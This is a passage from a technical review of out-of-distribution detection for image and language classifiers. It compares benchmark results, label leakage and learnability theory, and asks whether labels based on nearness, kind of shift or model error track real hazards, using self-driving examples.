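Models trained on images and text show the same pattern. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, as zero-shot classifiers, which measure how similar an image is to each class name and need no training on the task. The detection score was MCM, the highest of these similarities after a softmax. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that passed as familiar when the threshold let 95% of ImageNet images pass.

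| OOD data | Group | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 88.7 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| NINCO | Near | 79.9 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| Textures | Far | 59.5 | 54.1 | 42.7 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 43.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 31.9 | 30.5 | 28.0 |

The newer models do better on every row, but most near-OOD images still pass.

Small datasets are now much easier. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Balachandran's fine-tuned CIFAR-10 transformer reached an AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 90.6% for nearest-neighbour distance on the whole near-OOD group in 2023. Pretraining on ImageNet probably explains much of the gain, because it trains the model on many objects that appear in CIFAR-100 but are missing from the CIFAR-10 labels.

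Larger pretrained models can also work as detectors without any fine-tuning. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six such models and found that DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, beat the others by a wide margin with nearest-neighbour distance. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels. From the smallest to the largest version tested, average AUROC over a set of image tests rose from 0.984 to 0.994, and the lowest AUROC on any test rose from 0.864 to 0.970.

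### Why classifiers miss close inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes unknown ones. They trained a small network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then used dogs as the OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network could separate cats from trucks using features such as fur and legs, which dogs also have.

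To measure how much information the features lack, the researchers built an "oracle":

1. Take a classifier trained on ImageNet and compute its features for both ID and OOD images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features, using the correct ID and OOD labels. A real detector would not have these labels.
3. Measure the oracle's AUROC on images it was not trained on.
4. Count the shortfall from 1 as error that no detector using those features could remove.

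They tested four ImageNet classifiers this way. On the hardest data, a set of new classes called ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the images, and the shortfall was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2 model. The researchers call this error irreducible, but it is an estimate, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary through the feature space. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

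A detector may miss an unknown class even when the features contain the information needed to detect it. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, and most directions may be irrelevant to the unknown class. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown class differs from the training data by 5 standard deviations in just one feature. With 10 features, the squared distance separates the two with an AUROC of about 0.99. With 500 features, random variation in the other 499 obscures the difference, and the AUROC falls to about 0.71.

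Li and colleagues found this effect in real classifiers. When they restricted the detector to the directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar objects will turn up can't choose the directions in advance.

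Balachandran found a similar gap on text, documents and images. Across 19 test settings, a linear classifier with access to the labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors without the labels generally did worse, mostly by 0.02 to 0.10 on near-OOD data, but by 0.29 in the hardest case.

Scores based on logits have a further problem: they measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label applies, which can be high even for a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less confident about them. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ImageNet photographs.

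The researchers saw the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, but when the detector let 95% of familiar inputs pass, it also passed more than 95% of inputs from another dataset, SNLI. This is a clear failure of OOD detection. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may well answer many of these inputs correctly, in which case letting them pass would do no harm.

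Common remedies help only in some cases. In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of OOD images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for objects similar to that class's training examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as unknown, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

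A better model of the training data does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), the same density ratio that gives the best possible AUROC, but a generative model estimates only p(x). Li and colleagues give an example in which ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2. The most accurate model of the ID data has mean 0 and assigns low likelihood to values far from 0 in either direction. Moving the model's mean far below 0 makes it fit the ID data much worse but detect OOD data better, because larger values then get lower likelihoods.

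The researchers conclude that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained on ID data is fundamentally flawed. Their experiments support the narrower claim that success depends on whether the classifier happens to have learned the right features. Broad pretraining makes this more likely, as the CIFAR-10 results show, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps, but it doesn't guarantee detection of a particular unknown object.

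### A trained class among the unknowns

A near-OOD test can also produce a bad score because its builder made a mistake. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, and measured an AUROC of 0.326. This was worse than chance, so the detector tended to rank memos as more familiar than the ID test documents.

It was right to do so, because memos were one of the model's training classes and were among the detector's examples of familiar data. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the model and ran the test again. The AUROC rose to 0.911, and that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The correction involved 20 document models and 15 text models, so it does not depend on a single training run.

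If a trained class leaks into the out-of-distribution test set, it is easy to separate from the other classes with labels, because the model learned to do that, but hard to detect without them. Balachandran flags a test if a linear classifier trained with labels has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of two ordinary detectors is below 0.65. This rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean tests.

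The rule flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. That pair has no leak but is naturally hard, because CIFAR-100's detailed categories overlap substantially with CIFAR-10's broad ones. The standard image benchmarks therefore seem free of this mistake. The risk is greater when developers build their own near-OOD test by relabelling an existing class, a tempting way to get realistic data for a specific application.

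Other kinds of contamination do occur in well-known test sets, and a detector can be marked wrong for correctly labeling an image in-distribution. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), who found that over half the images in some OOD sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet classes. They built NINCO as a clean replacement. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet's validation images and in Places, a common far-OOD set.

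Balachandran also retracts an earlier claim that the gap between detection with and without labels widens as OOD data get closer to the training data. The correlation between the gap and distance had been −0.79, but the measure of distance was itself a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035. OpenOOD similarly uses detector performance to define "near" for its ImageNet groups, so low near-OOD scores there cannot show that resemblance makes an image hard to detect.

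### Detector rankings that change with the domain

A valid benchmark can still lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors with CLIP on seventeen ID datasets, including birds, satellite images and sketches. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. The table shows FPR95, in percent, for four detectors on five of the datasets.

| ID data | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
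|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24 | 32 | 0 | 70 |

NegLabel, which compares the image with class names and thousands of other words, is the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Mahalanobis distance shows the reverse pattern. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 or PE-Core also changed which of five detectors was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

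The reversals between MaxLogit and MCM occur because only MaxLogit keeps the overall level of similarity between an image and the class names. MaxLogit is the highest similarity between the image and any class name. MCM applies a softmax first, which removes any amount common to all the similarities. An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 therefore gets the same MCM score as one with 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18, although the first matches all three classes better. A photograph of a bird matches many bird names fairly well, so the overall level separates it from other images, which helps MaxLogit. An ImageNet photograph usually matches one of a thousand varied names much better than the rest, which favours MCM.

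The finding that every detector fails somewhere needs some qualification because, for most of the seventeen datasets, the researchers used one shared pool of OOD images and did not remove those that belonged to the ID classes. On the five datasets with their own OpenOOD test sets, MaxLogit and another detector, GL-MCM, stayed below 80%, while the other five detectors did not. The rankings still changed from one dataset to another. A developer who wants to detect unfamiliar objects on a road should therefore compare detectors on road images, with the model the car will use.

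### What detection requires in theory

Learning theory gives a more general account of when detection is possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that in several broad settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD data, and identifies practical conditions under which one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out several such conditions in detail.

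In their setup, the algorithm sees samples from the ID distribution but none from the OOD distribution. If a share α of later inputs is OOD, its risk is

risk = (1 − α) × (share of ID inputs flagged) + α × (share of OOD inputs passed)

OOD detection is learnable if an algorithm, given enough ID samples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible risk with high probability. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that the assumptions allow.

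If the two distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either, so perfect detection is impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if the distributions never overlap, because a finite set of samples leaves gaps. An input that falls between two training examples might be an ID input that the sample missed or an OOD input, and there is no way to tell which from the samples.

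A minimum distance between the distributions removes this ambiguity. If every OOD input lies more than τ from every possible ID input, any input within τ of a training example must be ID, so the algorithm can safely accept it and flag everything else. With more samples, the accepted region grows to cover the ID distribution. If the ID inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the researchers can calculate in advance how many samples are enough. Detection is also learnable under some other conditions, for example if the distributions don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly.

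Close inputs may be harder to detect for the same reason. Covering a region of width R in n dimensions with balls of radius τ takes roughly (R/τ)ⁿ balls. Halving the gap τ multiplies that number by about 2ⁿ, or about a thousand in ten dimensions. Real images have more structure than in this worst case, so detectors often do better than the theory suggests.

None of these conditions involves harm, and the risk formula, like AUROC, counts a missed plastic bag as heavily as a missed ladder.

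### Nearness and hazard

Nearness is how much an input resembles the training data, and hazard is what happens as a result of the input. For the car trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists, it is easy to find both hazardous and benign examples among near inputs and among far ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | A rope between two cars, one towing the other | A tandem bicycle |
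| **Far** | Thick smoke across the road | A hot-air balloon above the horizon |

The system will probably label the tandem as a cyclist and give it enough room, so failing to notice that it is new does no harm. The tow rope also appears in an almost entirely familiar scene, with two ordinary cars and a gap between them, but a system that overlooks the rope may steer into the gap. Smoke and the balloon both look very different from the training data, but only the smoke can hide a stopped car.

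Hazard can also change while the image stays the same. The tow rope endangers a car that is about to move into the gap, but not one that is staying in the next lane. A detector whose only input is the image gives both cases the same OOD score. To distinguish them, a system would need information about what the car is about to do.

Missing an unfamiliar class, such as the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, is not always dangerous. A self-driving car that mistakes a dog for a cat should brake either way, but in a veterinary clinic the same mistake could lead to the wrong dose of a drug.

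A detector can also be excellent at flagging unfamiliar inputs while the model often misclassifies familiar ones. In tests by De la Jara and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance separated handwritten digits from other images almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.2%, but CLIP identified only 38% of the digits correctly. If a system used CLIP to read doses from handwritten prescriptions, most of the danger would come from inputs that the detector correctly classifies as familiar.

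Good near-OOD detection is still necessary for safety with some hazards. If nothing else in the car can recognise a tow rope, the OOD detector has to catch it, and a detector that responds only to very unusual images will miss it.

A higher near-OOD score does not show that a detector has become better at catching hazards. Suppose half of the near-OOD test images show hazards such as tow ropes and half show harmless objects such as tandems, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on each half against ID images. A new version raises the AUROC on the harmless half to 1 and leaves the other at 0.80. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, so it rises from 0.80 to 0.90. But the car is no better at noticing tow ropes, and it now brakes for more tandems. SSB-hard, NINCO and CIFAR-100 have class labels but no hazard labels, so a benchmark that uses them could not distinguish this change from a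 real improvement in safety.

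## Labelling a shift by its kind: new classes against changed appearance

The easiest substitute for a hazard label is the kind of shift, which a benchmark's builders can determine from the class labels they already have. Under this rule, a detector must flag an image from a class that was absent from training and accept an image from a known class, even if it looks different from the training images. For example, a car's detector would have to flag a ladder and accept a pedestrian at night.

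The rule treats semantic shifts as hazardous and covariate shifts as benign. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting changed appearance. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new, and if the system refuses to answer whenever the detector flags a blurry image, it gains nothing from a classifier that can handle blur. Li and colleagues add that users often want a model to handle mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, and not just flag them. *COOkeD* (2025), which builds a detector from several classifiers, follows the same rule.

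### Full-spectrum testing

Older benchmarks rarely tested whether detectors accept known classes that look different. They left such images out or counted them as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put them on the ID side and sorted the test data into four groups. For a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the groups are as follows:

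| Group | Images | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST test images | Accept |
| Covariate-shifted ID | Postal digits (USPS), house numbers (SVHN) | Accept |
| Near-OOD | Letters (notMNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) | Flag |
| Far-OOD | Textures, objects, scenes | Flag |

SVHN is the usual far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, but it counts as familiar in this benchmark because it shows the same ten digits as the training images. A second benchmark adds corrupted images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10. A third uses a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. The classifier must also accept chest X-rays from two other sources, and a detector must flag CT scans and bone X-rays.

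Adding the changed-appearance images reversed some results. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for detecting the notMNIST letters.

| Score | ID: MNIST only | ID: MNIST, USPS and SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| ODIN | 89.9 | 29.0 |
| Energy | 99.7 | 25.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4 | 79.1 |

AUROC can be split by ID group, just as it can be split by hazardous and benign shifts. MNIST supplies 10,000 of the 45,330 ID images, or 22%. If the same network produced both energy figures, then 0.255 = 0.22 × 0.997 + 0.78 × a, where a is the AUROC for letters against the added digits, so a is about 0.05. The energy score would therefore rank a digit from USPS or SVHN as more unfamiliar than a letter about 95% of the time.

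The older test was easy because a detector could solve it using style alone. Yang, Zhou and Liu took the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which capture contrast and texture but hardly any content. A score based only on these statistics had an AUROC of at least 99.8% on all six OOD datasets when MNIST was the only ID data.

They then used the style score to correct for style. Their detector, SEM, estimates how probable an image's top-layer features are among the training data, and subtracts the log-probability of its style:

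SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) refers to the top-layer features and p(xₙ) to the style, and a high value indicates a familiar image. The subtraction leaves only content if content and style are independent, which is a strong assumption. SEM reached 96.7% on the letters in the full-spectrum test. On the X-ray benchmark, it detected CT scans with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3% for MSP. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs was only 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. Removing style discards a useful cue when the unfamiliar images look different from the familiar ones.

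### The same test on ImageNet

OpenOOD v1.5 applies the idea to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues added three datasets to the ID side:

- ImageNet-C, from which they drew 10,000 images, has 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions.
- ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs of the original classes.

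Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. The OOD images stayed the same, so the drop comes from the ID data. The table includes GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
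| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes as well as single classes, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2% on near-OOD data. AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC to 69.7%, the best result in 2023. A classifier built on DINOv2 did better than an ordinary network of the same type in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests.

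In the same experiment, the ordinary classifier labelled 76.2% of the standard test images correctly, but only 54.4% of the enlarged ID set. This matters for safety because a detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept every image in the enlarged set, including the nearly half that the classifier mislabels.

Full-spectrum ImageNet also mixes the effects of class and style, because paintings and corrupted photographs appear only on the ID side. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this by splitting the classes of each variant dataset into ID and OOD groups, so a detector must separate known from unknown classes among images of the same style. This is closer to driving, where fog blurs unknown objects, such as a ladder, as well as known ones, such as a pedestrian.

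In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted both the ID and OOD images at the highest severity. Detectors that rely on statistics from the training data dropped to an AUROC of around 0.5. Their own method keeps two running averages of image features, one for images it classifies as familiar and one for those it classifies as unfamiliar, and scores each new image by its relative distance from the two. Both averages shift as the weather changes. On corrupted ImageNet, the method beat the other detectors by at least 9 points of AUROC. However, the main tests mixed equal numbers of ID and OOD images in each batch. Unfamiliar objects are much rarer on a road, so a car would have few images from which to estimate the second average.

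### How ImageNet-OOD isolates new classes

Low full-spectrum scores could mean that detectors are bad at recognising new classes or that they respond too strongly to appearance. Separating the two explanations requires new-class images that otherwise look like the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built such a set from ImageNet-21K, whose images come from the same collection process as ImageNet's. They cleaned it in several steps:

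1. They removed the thousand ImageNet classes and every broader or narrower class in the WordNet hierarchy of terms. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it overlaps with "ice cream", an ImageNet class.
2. They removed all living things, for which the hierarchy is unreliable. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not list cattle under it.
3. They removed classes that a classifier might treat as a known class in a new form. A network that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect tell animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it.
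4. They compared the remaining candidates with related ImageNet classes by eye and dropped those that people can't tell apart, such as viola and violin. Selecting the final classes took 20 hours.
5. They spent another six hours removing images that seemed to have the wrong label.

The resulting set has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The second step makes the test cleaner but less relevant to driving, because the set has no animals that might run into the road.

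The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over the networks. ReAct and ASH-B modify the network's internal activations before computing a score, and Max-Cosine uses only the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for new-class detection. The first four numeric columns use ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data, each with different ID images, and the last uses OpenImage-O with ordinary ImageNet images as ID.

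| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Max-Logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 76.0 |
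| Max-Cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| ASH-B | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 |

Every detector scored below 50% on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of all thousand classes. Nearest-neighbour distance ranked a drawing of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one 74% of the time. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the oldest score, was the least affected.

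On ordinary ImageNet images, the best improvement over MSP was 0.9 points, from Max-Cosine. ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but lost to it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where ViM's 4.3-point lead also disappeared. Among the images on which these detectors differed most from MSP, ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B pictures that look like text. This may explain the lost leads, since OpenImage-O comes from a different source and seems to have more such pictures.

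These results are from 2023, and newer networks do better. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, from October 2026, includes tests of a ConvNeXtV2 network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On NINCO, the energy score, the later of the two, still had almost the same AUROC as MSP (88.6% compared with 88.5%), but its FPR95 was much lower, at 33.0% compared with 45.4%, so it may be the better choice at that threshold. On SSB-hard, the energy score's AUROC was 2.5 points higher than MSP's, but the network's pretraining data included SSB-hard's classes.

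### Sensitivity to appearance

Drawings may be easier to flag simply because they are further from ImageNet than the new-class photographs. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured distances with a separate network trained on other images without labels. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet image. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions better than the new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

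A small change to one photograph had a similar effect. All four scores originally ranked a picture of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked it as more familiar than only 62% of those images.

This sensitivity makes detectors discard images that the classifier labelled correctly. At the threshold that flagged 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, MSP discarded 18% of the correctly classified images in ordinary ImageNet, 42% of those in ImageNet-R and 54% of those in ImageNet-C. For ViM, the shares were 22%, 69% and 85%.

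The researchers also ran detectors on five networks with random, untrained weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should be close to 50%, and on ImageNet-OOD it was. But the detectors ranked blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so their scores respond to some image statistics even without any learning. This bias does not explain the main results, because the untrained networks tended to rank ImageNet-R images as familiar, while the trained ones ranked them as unfamiliar.

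### Where the small gains come from

The study repeated the comparison on the same data with a different label, on the argument that a detector should catch the classifier's mistakes. In this version, called failure detection, a detector must accept images that the classifier gets right and flag all others, including every image from a new class.

| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | OpenImage-O |
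|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 86.9 | 90.0 |
| Max-Logit | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 89.2 |
| Energy | 75.5 | 66.4 | 70.9 | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.1 | 58.4 | 51.0 | 65.9 | 74.5 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 82.5 | 88.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 51.9 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 55.0 | 68.7 |
| Max-Cosine | 73.5 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| ASH-B | 67.7 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
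| ReAct | 60.2 | 47.9 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 80.4 |

MSP scores best in every column. On ordinary ImageNet images, Max-Logit scores 0.7 points higher than MSP at new-class detection but 2.8 points lower at failure detection, although both tests require detectors to flag the new classes.

Splitting the known-class images by whether the classifier was right explains the difference. In separating the images it got right from new classes, Max-Logit has an AUROC of 86.3%, slightly below MSP's 86.9%. For the images it got wrong, Max-Logit has 61.8% and MSP has 54.7%. If the classifier is right 76% of the time, the overall new-class AUROC is therefore 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2% for MSP and 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4% for Max-Logit.

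Max-Logit's whole advantage comes from scoring misclassified images of known classes as more familiar. This counts as an improvement when shifts are labelled by kind, because those images belong to known classes. In a driving system, the same scoring would produce fewer alarms when the system mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost.

### One score for many kinds of shift

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first published in October 2025, tested whether the size of a detector's score can distinguish new classes from changed appearance. It used five sets of OOD images for CIFAR-10: images with small adversarial changes, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. All five sets scored higher than ordinary images, but their scores overlapped heavily. With every detector the researchers used, the adversarial and mirrored images scored closest to normal,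 and the butterflies and digits scored furthest from it.

They then trained a small neural network to predict from the score which set an image came from. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the accuracy in percent. The ImageNet results are for five other OOD sets.

| Input to the small network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 43.1 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.6 | 19.0 |
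| Ten detectors' scores together | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| DISC, the paper's method | 71.3 | 62.0 |

DISC uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from training images. It adds noise to an input at several levels and has the model remove it. At each level it measures how the result differs from the input in pixels, structure, texture and perceived content, and it keeps these measurements as a list instead of combining them into one score. On ImageNet this recovers much more information about the type of shift than the existing scores do. On CIFAR-10 the existing scores do just as well when used together, so the main limitation there was relying on a single number. DISC takes more computation than an ordinary score, and the small network needs labelled examples of each type of shift, which a developer won't have for objects nobody foresaw.

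The paper also proves a limit on single scores. Inputs that share a given score can be split into two groups, such as ladders and bags. One new distribution can contain fewer ladders at that score and another fewer bags, while the total number of inputs at each score stays the same. The original data and both new distributions then have the same distribution of scores, so no threshold can tell them apart. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It doesn't require the score to be a single number, so it also applies to a list of measurements if different inputs can share the same list. The case for DISC therefore depends on the experiments.

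### Fog and an unknown bird

A detector could identify the kind of shift perfectly and still be poor at identifying danger. Fog doesn't change what the objects on the road are, so the rule requires the detector to accept a foggy image. But if the fog stops the car's classifier from finding a pedestrian, accepting the image may lead to a crash. A bird of an unknown species on a roadside fence belongs to a new class, so the detector must flag it, although the car can safely ignore it.

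Thick fog does not fit the formal definition of covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to stay the same. An almost uniformly grey image could show an empty road or a hidden pedestrian. Datasets of corrupted images avoid this problem by copying the label from the clear photograph, so the label is correct even though neither a person nor a model could recover it from the corrupted image.

A detector can separate new classes from changed appearance perfectly and still fail to separate hazardous shifts from benign ones. Suppose a test set has 400 images of new objects and 600 of known objects in fog or darkness, and a quarter of each kind is hazardous. A detector that flags all the new objects and nothing else flags 100 of the 250 hazardous images and 300 of the 750 harmless ones, which is 40% of both. For a yes-or-no score, AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so its AUROC for hazardous against benign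 shifts is 0.5, no better than chance. If 60% of the new objects and 10% of the other images were hazardous, the same detector's AUROC would be 0.79. A developer could estimate these shares by labelling a sample of shifted images for harm before using kind as a substitute for hazard.

Papers differ on whether changed appearance counts as OOD, so the same detector response can be right in one test and wrong in another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as shifts to detect, so flagging a blurred photo of a dog counts as a success there but as a false alarm in full-spectrum OpenOOD.

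In medicine, there can be a good reason to flag changed appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied photographs of skin lesions marked with ink. The ink doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, but the researchers treat these images as OOD because such marks make the classifier less accurate. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, so the colour of the ink could affect whether the detector flags an image.

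Some hazards involve neither new classes nor changed appearance. Hodge and colleagues describe concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. If a new traffic law gave an existing lane marking a different meaning, the road would look the same as in the training data, but the correct response would change. A detector that uses only images could not detect this kind of shift, and full-spectrum testing has no group for it.

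### The case for labelling by kind

Labelling shifts by kind has practical advantages over labelling them by hazard. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky needed only about 26 hours to manually select and review almost 32,000 images. Labelling that many by hazard would require someone to specify what system receives each image and what that system would do next. Labels by kind also don't depend on any one model, so a test set remains valid after a developer retrains the network, and researchers can use it to compare networks.

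There is also a safety argument for labelling shifts this way. A classifier with a fixed list of classes will always mislabel an object from outside the list, but it may correctly label a pedestrian in fog. New classes are therefore a reasonable place to look for errors, though some errors, like labelling a tandem as a cyclist, do no harm.

The label depends on the list of classes, though not on the model. If the list contains "bird", a photograph of an unknown species shows a known class with a changed appearance, and the detector must accept it. If the list contains individual species, the same photograph shows a new class and the detector must flag it, even though the car faces the same danger in both cases.

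Knowing the kind of shift still helps developers decide what to do about a hazard. A car that misses ladders needs training images of ladders, while one that misses pedestrians in fog may need a lower speed limit or a radar. A test that records both kind and hazard could report the AUROC for hazardous against benign shifts separately for new classes and for changed appearance, so that developers can see which kind their detector handles worse.

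## Labelling an input by whether the model gets it wrong

A test can also label each input by whether the deployed model gets it wrong. A detector must then flag a foggy image if the car's classifier misses the pedestrian in it, but accept the image if the classifier finds the pedestrian. The ImageNet-OOD study uses this failure-detection task, which some researchers call out-of-model-scope detection. To label each input, the test compares the model's prediction with the correct answer supplied by human annotators.

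### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it handles correctly:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor accepts every input x for which the model's output matches the correct answer, Ω(x), and rejects all others. A perfect OOD detector accepts every input from the training distribution and rejects all others. The two therefore differ on inputs inside the distribution that the model gets wrong and inputs outside it that the model gets right.

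OOD labels require the builder of a test to decide whether altered images still belong to the training distribution. For example, Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images to a level that cut a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Error labels avoid this decision because they depend only on whether the network classifies each image correctly.

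### A label that changes with the model

If a developer replaces the model, the scope changes and so do the labels. This limits what some detectors can do, as an argument from three premises shows:

1. An input is hazardous, under this label, if the deployed model gets it wrong.
2. Two models trained on the same inputs can get different inputs wrong.
3. A detector that uses only the input and the training inputs gives an input the same score whichever model the developer deploys.

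Suppose model A gets a foggy image right and a dark image wrong, while model B does the opposite. A detector for A should score the dark image higher, and a detector for B the foggy one. The third premise implies that one detector cannot rank the images both ways, even with a separate threshold for each model.

The size of the problem depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. If exactly one of two models is right on a share d of the inputs, a detector that makes the same decisions for both must be mistaken on at least d/2 of the inputs for at least one of them.

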